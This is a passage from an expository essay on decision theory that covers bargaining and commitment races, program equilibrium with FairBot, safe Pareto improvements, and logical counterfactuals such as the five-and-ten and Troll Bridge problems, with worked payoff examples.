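Always demand $8: 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $0 = $7.20

Demand $5, but accept $2 from someone who insists on $8: 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $2 = $4.70

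Ann prefers always to demand $8, and given her prior, she has no reason to rewrite herself to follow the second policy. If Beth has the same prior about Ann as Ann has about Beth, she also always demands $8, and they both get nothing. Even then, neither wants to change, because each still judges her policy by her original prior.

Reflective consistency requires each agent to approve of her own policy, given what she expects of others. It does not require two agents' expectations to match, so it can't select one of the many equilibria for them.

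### Cooperators among unrecognised defectors

Dai's list includes another puzzle about agents who can't identify each other. Suppose 90 percent of a population are updateless agents who reason so similarly that they all make the same choice, and 10 percent follow CDT. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody can tell who is who. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls traditional: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The updateless agents cooperate and the causal agents defect, so on average they get:

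Cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

The updateless agents know this and still have no reason to defect. If one of them defected, the others would too, and everyone would get 1. Cooperating is better for them as long as they make up more than a third of the population.

But the causal agents have no reason to change either. Nobody can read their code, so a causal agent who became updateless wouldn't influence anyone else's choice, and her average payoff would fall from 4.6 to 2.7. In this population CDT is reflectively consistent, which weakens the argument that causal agents would want to become updateless. If agents multiplied in proportion to their payoffs, the cooperators' share would fall from 90 to about 84 percent in one generation.

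Yudkowsky (2016) gives two replies in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*. He uses LDT, or logical decision theory, as a collective name for timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. In his first reply, he imagines an agent, LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs just enough from the other LDT agents' that she doesn't choose in lockstep with them. She would defect and do as well as the causal agent in the tournament, and better in Newcomb's problem. On this view, the causal agent does well because her choice is uncorrelated with the others', whatever her theory. But real agents will rarely have identical code, and if a small difference is enough to break the correlation, updateless agents may not cooperate with one another very often.

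His second reply is that the tournament is unfair, because the LDT agent's opponents mirror her choice and the causal agent's opponents don't. He compares it to a case where a $20 bill is lying in the street, and two days ago Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill, and the causal agent takes it and thinks they both had the same opportunity.

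Yudkowsky concedes that this example seems to refute, at least technically, the claim that LDT agents do well on a strictly wider class of fair problems than causal agents. He also admits that the tournament looks like a natural situation. In a comment on his page, Jaime Sevilla Molina argues that the LDT agents aren't losing, because any of them would do worse by defecting. That's true and explains why they cooperate, but it doesn't give the causal agents a reason to join them.

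### Programs that read each other's code

The defectors profit only because nobody can recognise them. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and nobody can exploit them. But as Critch points out, this is fragile. If someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy, the programs no longer match and both defect.

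Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with proof. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem, which made it hard for a machine to trust its successor, now helps. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

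1. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.
4. Both programs therefore find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate with it, even if their code differs. If one player switches to a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects too, so that player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. In the mixed population, FairBots would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and defectors would get 1.

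This requires each program to read the code the other will actually run, and to have enough time to find the proof. It also requires axioms that prove only true statements, or FairBot might cooperate with a defector.

But reading code doesn't settle how to divide $10. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that if two fixed actions are in equilibrium in the original game, then programs that always take those actions are in equilibrium in the program game. "Always demand $8" and "always demand $2" are therefore in equilibrium, whichever player runs which. Proof-based programs don't help if they look for different agreements. If Ann's program requires a proof that Beth will take $4, and Beth's requires a proof that Ann will take $5, neither program finds its proof.

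*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. The first person values a meeting in slot 1 at 3 and in any other slot at 1. The second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but yields to a program that never yields. So each submits a program that never yields, and they don't meet, even though the programs could read each other perfectly and each person made the best choice given their own beliefs.

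### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Beth could also make it unprofitable for Ann to demand $8. If Beth accepts every offer, Ann will offer her very little. If she refuses every offer below the $5 she considers fair, a tiny disagreement about fairness leaves both with nothing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes Yudkowsky's compromise, which is to accept an unfair offer with a probability low enough that the other side doesn't profit from making it.

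Suppose Ann offers $4 and keeps $6. Beth accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so Ann averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, which she could have had by offering an even split. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* suggests a formula for the chance of accepting an offer of q dollars when q is below 5:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The exponent is slightly above 1 so that Ann's average falls a little further with each dollar she tries to take:

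| Ann offers | Beth accepts | Ann's average | Beth's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |

If Ann knows that Beth responds this way, she has nothing to gain by committing to $8. If Ann made an honest mistake about what is fair, they still reach a deal most of the time.

As with blackmail, this works only if Ann's demand depends on how she expects Beth to respond. If Ann would demand $8 anyway, Beth gets an average of 76 cents less than she would by taking the $2. Beth also has to know what is fair. Yudkowsky's earlier *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, because utilities have no common scale on which to divide gains evenly.

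His rule there is to accept less than your fair share only if the other player also gets less than you think is fair for her. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and she thinks you should get 11 and she should get 13. If you accept her split, you reward her self-serving idea of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for her, since she would have got 12 by agreeing with you.

A reader proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the *other* considers her fair share. You would then get 11 and she would get 12, which is better for both. But your idea of fairness would now affect only her payoff, and hers only yours, so each of you could threaten to lower the other's payoff without reducing your own. The waste in Yudkowsky's version gives both players a reason not to do this. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised his idea by giving each player a set of outcomes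 in which she doesn't feel exploited.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) applies graded punishment to commitment races. Two agents each commit to demanding a share of a pie before looking at the other's commitments. Each also commits to destroying some of the other's share if its own demand isn't fully met. If both demand 51 percent, the punishments leave each with 47 percent, so a small overlap wastes 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it. The author argues that agents could take their time, since they can avoid simulating one another until they have committed.

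In an update, the author gave this solution a 75 percent chance of working, but reported a potentially fatal flaw three days later. An agent would gain by making an exception for opponents who committed to an ultimatum without first considering whether she would do so. Giving in to these opponents can't encourage them, because they never took her response into account. But if agents make this exception, rash commitments become advantageous again, and the race may resume.

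### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can also try to make clashes less harmful instead of preventing them. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever would have happened otherwise. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war, without having to agree on who deserves it.

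DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and checks whether the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome. If so, and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, both could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, and each person would get 1 instead of 0.

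The players may disagree about which improvement to make, so a refined version lets each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can then expect at least the lowest payoff she would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one on which no Pareto improvement is possible. The proof assumes each player is certain that nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

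In the scheduling example, the guaranteed payoff is 1. In Ann and Beth's game, it is $0, because an efficient division can give all $10 to one of them. If the rules allowed only demands between $2 and $8, each would be guaranteed $2.

That guarantee could leave them worse off, though, if it changed how they behaved. Suppose a clash now pays each of them $2. Committing to $8 is then never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other waits. If both commit for that reason, each gets $2, less than the $3.20 they averaged when a clash paid nothing. They can rely on the improvement only if they don't commit more often once clashes are less harmful.

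Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by improving every outcome in a way that preserves the players' incentives. In their version of Chicken, the players first bind themselves to a replacement game:

| | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
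| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the differences between outcomes, so every comparison comes out the same way as before. For instance, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability one-sixth. The extra utility comes from letting the second player concede, which she would never normally do. Conceding gives the first player 8 and her 0. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the replacement game, the second player actually concedes and the first pays her 3.

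The players must make binding commitments and expect to play the replacement game the same way as the original, but they don't have to agree on who would have won the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, explicitly assumes that players expect to play both games alike. This assumption is plausible for agents who respond only to the structure of a game, but less so for agents who treat the replacement as a chance to renegotiate.

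This method also fails for Ann and Beth if they have only the $10. When one gets $8 and the other $2, neither can gain unless the other loses, so a safe improvement must leave both payoffs unchanged. A rule that multiplies a player's payoffs by one number and adds another can keep both 8 and 2 fixed only if it changes nothing, so the payoff from a clash stays at zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. Ann and Beth could make their demands as before, but commit to always collecting the full $10 and giving it to the outsider if their demands clash. If a clash has a 36 percent chance, this promise is worth $3.60, so the outsider can pay them $1.80 each in advance. They get this money whatever happens, so their incentives stay the same, and each averages $5 instead of $3.20. The outsider must be able to estimate how often they will clash, and must trust them not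 to secretly agree on their demands after being paid.

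## How can an agent reason about a choice it will not make?

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) compares her options by supposing that her decision function outputs each of them in turn. But a function has only one output for a given input. If hers outputs "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, then it can no more output "two-box" than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal 7,337. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation had an output it doesn't have, and FDT needs at least one to compare two options.

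Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. They would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement and revises the agent's beliefs to fit a world where it is true. The agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define this operation, so they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on the output of her decision function. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but FDT needs a wider kind of graph, and they say that working out how to infer it is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

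The agent might try to avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. That supposition is possible, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she actually uses. To work out what the predictor would forecast, she would have to imagine its model of that function behaving like some other function, which is the impossible supposition again.

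A critic might say that an FDT agent is deluded, since nobody can control a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal agent with a deterministic brain is no better off, because she can physically perform only one act and still compares several. This answers the charge of delusion, but what the FDT agent supposes is harder to make sense of. We can describe a consistent world in which the past was slightly different and the causal agent acted otherwise, but not one in which the same function gives a different output for the same input.

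Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be contradictions. But a mathematician doesn't know which ones, whereas an agent that understands its own code may be able to prove what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein give a closer comparison in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. We can imagine how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This reasoning would still seem sensible if somebody proved that P ≠ NP. Standard logic doesn't explain why, because a contradiction implies every statement, including that encryption would be fine.

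### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* shows how an agent that reasons carefully about itself can end up taking the $5.

The agent is a program that has its own code and the code of its world, in which it receives the value of whichever bill it takes. It searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

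We would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then, given enough time, I will find a proof of it and take the 5.
2. If I take the 5, I get 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. I also don't take the 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well.
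4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of step 4 into a proof of P, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It hasn't made a logical error, and P is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help because the proof is valid, and experience doesn't help because the agent never finds out what it would get by taking the $10.

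The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. We could instead have it search for proofs about what each bill leads to, shortest first, and then take the better bill. In this simple world it would take the $10, because "if I take the $10, I get $10" has a very short proof. But if we replace the world with one that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

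A better design goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. Soares and Fallenstein call this proof-based UDT. In a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, the payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone cooperator. The agent first looks for a proof that some action gets it 3 and finds none. Because its twin runs the same code, it then finds a proof that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates.

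This agent avoids spurious proofs because of how it would act on them. Suppose it could prove that it won't take some action. By the logic of step 3, it could then prove that the action leads to the best outcome on its list. It would then take either that action, which would make its axioms inconsistent, or another action that it had also proved leads to the best outcome. So if the axioms are consistent, either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action it can prove it won't take. In the second case, all the proofs it finds describe real consequences.

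The method has two serious limits. It needs a proof that an action leads to an outcome, so it can't account for probabilities. It also goes wrong when we use it to assess another program. Suppose a program always picks "low" from a list of low, medium and high, with values 1, 2 and 3. Because we can prove that the program never picks medium, we can also prove that "if it picks medium, it gets 3", and the method may rank medium as the program's best option.

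### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs more directly. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. A consistent agent with this rule can never prove what it will do, so it can't dismiss an option just because it won't choose it. But the rule creates a new problem, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat.

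An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 to it, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", and that outcome is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does this only if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. They are consistent, so the bridge is safe.

In simplified form, the agent crosses if it can prove that crossing gets it 10, and otherwise wades. Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons:

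1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose I cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing gets me 10.
3. My axioms can check that I found this proof, so they also prove that I cross. They therefore prove both that I get 10 and that I get −10.
4. So my axioms are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now sure that crossing would be a disaster, so it wades. The decision is understandable, because no consistent agent of this kind can prove its own axioms consistent, so it can't prove the bridge safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty, because it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it has proved that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

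In a version with probabilities, the decision looks wrong as well. This agent gives probability 0 to anything it can disprove. It normally takes the act with the higher expected utility and wades if there is a tie, but its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove B, the statement that crossing gets it −10. It then values crossing at −10, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if B is provable, B is true, and Löb's theorem again shows that B is provable.

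The size of the loss makes no difference to the agent. Suppose the explosion costs only 0.000001, and an ordinary gambler thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her reasoning is unsound. She values crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001, or almost 9.9, so she crosses. The agent assigns probability 1 to an explosion if it crosses, so it gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid losing a millionth.

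Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, where an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign that something is wrong with her body. The agent at the bridge likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of a fault in its logic. Demski now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he is generally not satisfied with how the original problem is set up.

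One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because it would cross only if it had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply in the same discussion compares the choice to a chess move. A player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. If she assumes that she would make it only if she had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move just because she habitually rejects it.

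Troll Bridge is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing as well as to the crossing. So failing to collect the 10 wouldn't by itself count against a decision theory. But the case is still evidence against this way of working out consequences, because the agent is wrong about what would happen. The case is also hard to dismiss as a flaw in one program, since the chicken rule that leads to the problem is there to prevent the more common five-and-ten problem.

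Another proposal was to judge counterfactuals by proof length. Garrabrant conjectured that if "X implies Y" has a much shorter proof than "X implies not-Y", then Y would follow from X. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample similar to Troll Bridge. One action pays 10 if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and any other action pays 5. The agent can prove that the first action would pay 0 and has no proof that it wouldn't, so the conjecture implies that it would pay 0. But since the axioms are consistent, it would actually have paid 10.

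### The agent that simulates its predictor

Even an updateless agent may take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it can calculate the predictor's forecast. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares a case where this happens with one where it doesn't.

Both cases use two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set for whole numbers, and ZFC is a stronger set that covers most of mathematics and can prove that PA is sound. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do and fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest ($1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0), looking for a proof that one of its actions gets it that amount, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

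| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to a fixed length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | ZFC, up to a fixed length | PA, without limit | two boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can't run through the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. So if the predictor proves that the agent will one-box, the agent will one-box. Conversely, the agent's own search is finite, so PA can retrace it step by step and prove how it ends. The agent can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes. It finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

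In the second case, the agent has enough time to retrace the predictor's search. If the search leads the predictor to fill the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes gets it $1,001,000, and takes both. If the search leads the predictor to leave the box empty, the agent proves that taking both gets it $1,000 and taking one gets it nothing, and again takes both. The predictor has stronger axioms than the agent and can prove all this in a few steps, so it leaves the box empty.

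The second agent has far more computing power than the first but ends up with $999,000 less. A commenter on the post points out that this agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have no good reason to think the forecast will match its choice, in which case two-boxing would be right. The commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would get it nothing and fails to prove it would get the million.

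FDT gives the right answer here if somebody supplies the graph. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the forecast, the agent recalculates the forecast for each output, even if it has already worked out the actual forecast. But an agent that has to find the arrow for itself won't find it by proving things about the forecast, because a proved forecast no longer seems to depend on anything. To avoid this, the agent would have to be updateless about logic, and how to do that is an unsolved problem that also arises in commitment races.

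### What counts as the same function?

Drawing the graph also means deciding which parts of the world compute the agent's decision function. It is easy to tell that two calculators from one factory compute the same function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if somebody had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it.

It is even less clear what to do about an opponent who only resembles the agent. Suppose that in their prisoner's dilemma the opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the opponent, the two options are worth:

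Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. If the 80 percent match is only a statistical regularity, like the one between smoking and the lesion, the graph has no such arrow. Defecting is then worth 1 more whatever the opponent does, so the agent defects. People who agree on how often the two players match can still disagree about whether the graph should include the arrow.

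*Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies, and that its control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens. In this game, cooperation is worthwhile only if control counts as at least 75 percent, but nobody has a rule for calculating the percentage. People face a further difficulty because they can't read their own source code, so they can't treat their likeness to someone else as a well-defined mathematical question. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this as an open problem.

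The philosophical version of this worry is that there may be no fact about which function a physical thing computes. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If we let high voltage mean "true", the circuit computes "and". If we let it mean "false", the same circuit computes "or". If FDT's advice depended on such labels, we could change what an agent ought to do by relabeling the voltages in its circuits.

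Yudkowsky and Soares say that they talk about functions to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on whether functions exist. They can therefore reply that the labels don't matter, because two identical circuits give the same output voltage for the same inputs however we label them, and the payoffs depend on the voltages. Proof-based UDT makes this reply more precise. It assumes that the agent's program outputs a certain action and looks for a proof of what payoff follows, without searching the world for copies of the agent. If a disguised copy affects the payoff, the proof will account for it without anyone having to recognise the copy.

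I think this is a good answer for exact copies in a world we can write down as a program. It doesn't help with the opponent who matches the agent 80 percent of the time, because his choice doesn't follow with certainty from the agent's.

CDT has a milder form of the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal graph needs a single node for the agent's act, but an accurate description of a machine contains only transistors. Somebody has to decide which transistors make up "the act". This is usually easy, but it is harder for an agent spread over several computers.

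### Do we have to suppose something impossible?

Schwarz doubts that FDT needs logical counterfactuals. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the problem she faces. Such agents could exist, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything logically impossible.

Supposing that the agent had been a different kind of person seems to work for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor who examined her would have seen the difference and made a different forecast. It works less well for a twin in another room. If she alone had been different, her twin would have stayed as he was, and they would no longer have been twins. Updateless CDT has the same problem, since it one-boxes but still defects against a twin. To get cooperation, the agent would have to suppose that her twin changes with her, and she would again need a rule for who else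 changes.

One of Schwarz's three further objections to the impossible supposition concerns what follows from it. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that the function had recommended two-boxing implies that the closed box would have been empty, but also that it would have held a million dollars and a round square, because everything follows from an impossible supposition.

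His second objection is that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, and someone who is certain of a statement should also be certain of what it implies. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's to show that FDT is a proper form of expected utility theory, and the theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

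The third objection is about how much else changes under the supposition. Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that one event had gone differently, but a claim about a function isn't limited to any time or place. If the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, should she keep its answers to all other problems fixed? If not, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

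Schwarz gives an example in which supposing a different choice means supposing a different past. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT tells him to have children. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since their theory treats the father as an earlier copy of the son's decision process. Or they could deny that two men in different decades, with different beliefs and desires, compute the same function on the same input. Without a rule for when two people compute the same function, we can't tell what FDT advises here, so the example doesn't settle whether its advice is bad.

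Their general answer is that the agent's suppositions are tools for reasoning rather than beliefs about other worlds. She needs to reason only about how a predictor's forecast would change if her function's output did, not about every impossibility. This makes the first two objections less pressing, since suppositions used this way can be incomplete and don't have to obey the laws of probability. But she still has to know what to suppose, which is the subject of the third objection.

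### Adding uncertainty

Real machines sometimes fail, so no agent should be completely certain of what it will do. A little uncertainty might be enough to make sense of the acts an agent doesn't expect to perform.

Giving every act a positive probability removes the division by zero that makes EDT undefined for acts the agent is certain not to take, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the $5 and would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If the damage would cost it $100, it values taking the $10 at 10 − 100 = −$90, so it keeps taking the $5. Soares and Fallenstein add that, conditional on taking the better option, such an agent would pay a large sum to have someone reset it. Its probabilities are accurate, since taking the $10 really is a sign of damage, but that is true only because the agent reasons this way.

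An agent can also find a spurious proof when it is uncertain about its situation. If it is 95 percent sure it is in the five-and-ten problem, it can go through the same proof conditional on being in that problem.

### Learning by exploring

A stronger remedy is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent occasionally choose an action at random. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will sometimes take the $10, get $10, and learn that this is better than taking the $5. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

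By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it does something *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a rule. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire a person who would steal. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, which might then pay well, but an applicant who steals as a rule wouldn't get the job.

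A repeated Newcomb's problem shows the effect. Suppose the predictor always foresees the agent's usual choice but can't foresee its random ones. While the agent usually one-boxes, the closed box is full, so it gets $1,000,000 on ordinary rounds and $1,001,000 when it explores by two-boxing. It learns that two-boxing pays more and switches. The predictor foresees this new habit, so the closed box is now empty. Two-boxing gets the agent $1,000 and the occasional one-boxing gets it nothing, so it never switches back and ends up behaving like a causal agent. If the predictor could foresee the random choices too, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and the agent would learn to one-box.

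Random exploration doesn't get an agent that reasons logically across the bridge either, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without a good reason, and crossing at random counts as that. The agent can prove that if it could prove crossing to be bad, it would cross only by exploring or through the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in both cases. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad, so it doesn't choose to cross. An agent that learns from experience and proves nothing has a better chance. If it starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it crosses on rounds when it isn't exploring, finds the bridge safe and keeps crossing.

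### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including truths about its own code. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this requirement. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements, set so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

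This gives an agent sensible uncertainty about what it will do and about the results of calculations it hasn't finished, but no way to determine what would follow if a calculation came out differently. If the agent conditions on its own output, it reasons as an evidential agent does, and it needs exploration to keep its estimates for rare actions from becoming arbitrary.

According to *Troll Bridge*, such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary round, and then stop when it finds the proof that crossing leads to disaster. Demski leaves out the details of this case, but if he is right, a long record of safe crossings doesn't keep the agent from accepting the argument.

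### Looking from the outside

When we describe the five-and-ten problem from the outside, the right answer is obvious. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is because we have already done the hard part, which is separating the agent from the rest of the world. We can then replace the agent with one that takes the $5 or one that takes the $10 and compare the results. An agent inside the world isn't given this separation and has to work out how to make it.

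There may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents find useful. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this wouldn't remove the puzzle, because people do choose the $10, and no one can yet explain how. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that she would do so only if she had gone blind. These beliefs are harmless because they still make the $5 look worse. The program that takes the $5 has equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10, but they sustain its mistake by making the $10 look worse.

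Demski goes further in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggesting that looking for the one correct procedure has misled researchers and that counterfactuals may be subjective in the way that probabilities are. Two people can reasonably give different probabilities to rain, but each person's probabilities for rain and no rain have to add up to one. Rational counterfactual beliefs might likewise have to meet only a few coherence conditions.

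This blocks the bridge argument, which assumes that an agent that has proved "if I cross, I get −10" will not cross. If the agent's counterfactual beliefs can differ from what it can prove about the act, it may accept the proof, still judge that crossing would turn out well, and cross. But this view might also allow the beliefs of the agent that takes the $5, so the coherence conditions have to rule those out without bringing back the bridge argument.

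### Making false forecasts harmless

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, offers a way to handle predictors without supposing that a function has a false output. The agent considers a set of hypotheses and judges each option by the hypothesis under which it does worst. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it needs two hypotheses, one for each forecast. Each also says that the agent will receive an unlimited reward if it proves the forecast wrong:

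| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never receives the reward, because the predictor is never wrong. The reward serves only to stop a mistaken forecast from being the worst case, so that the agent compares only the cases that can happen. The cautious buyer who judged each of the seller's boxes by its least favourable probabilities did not include such a reward in his reasoning, so he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

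The method replaces an impossible supposition with an ordinary calculation, but the agent must already have hypotheses that pick out the predictor and specify what would prove her wrong. This is easy if the predictor announces her forecast, but for a stranger who merely thinks a little like the agent, it is as hard as deciding where to draw the arrow in a dependency graph.

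## Which beliefs should an updateless agent commit from?

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. This causes no trouble in most puzzles because the prior is given, such as the belief that Omega's coin is fair. A real agent has to start from a cruder prior, and it stays bound by that prior even after it has learned better. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless decision theory (UDT) makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

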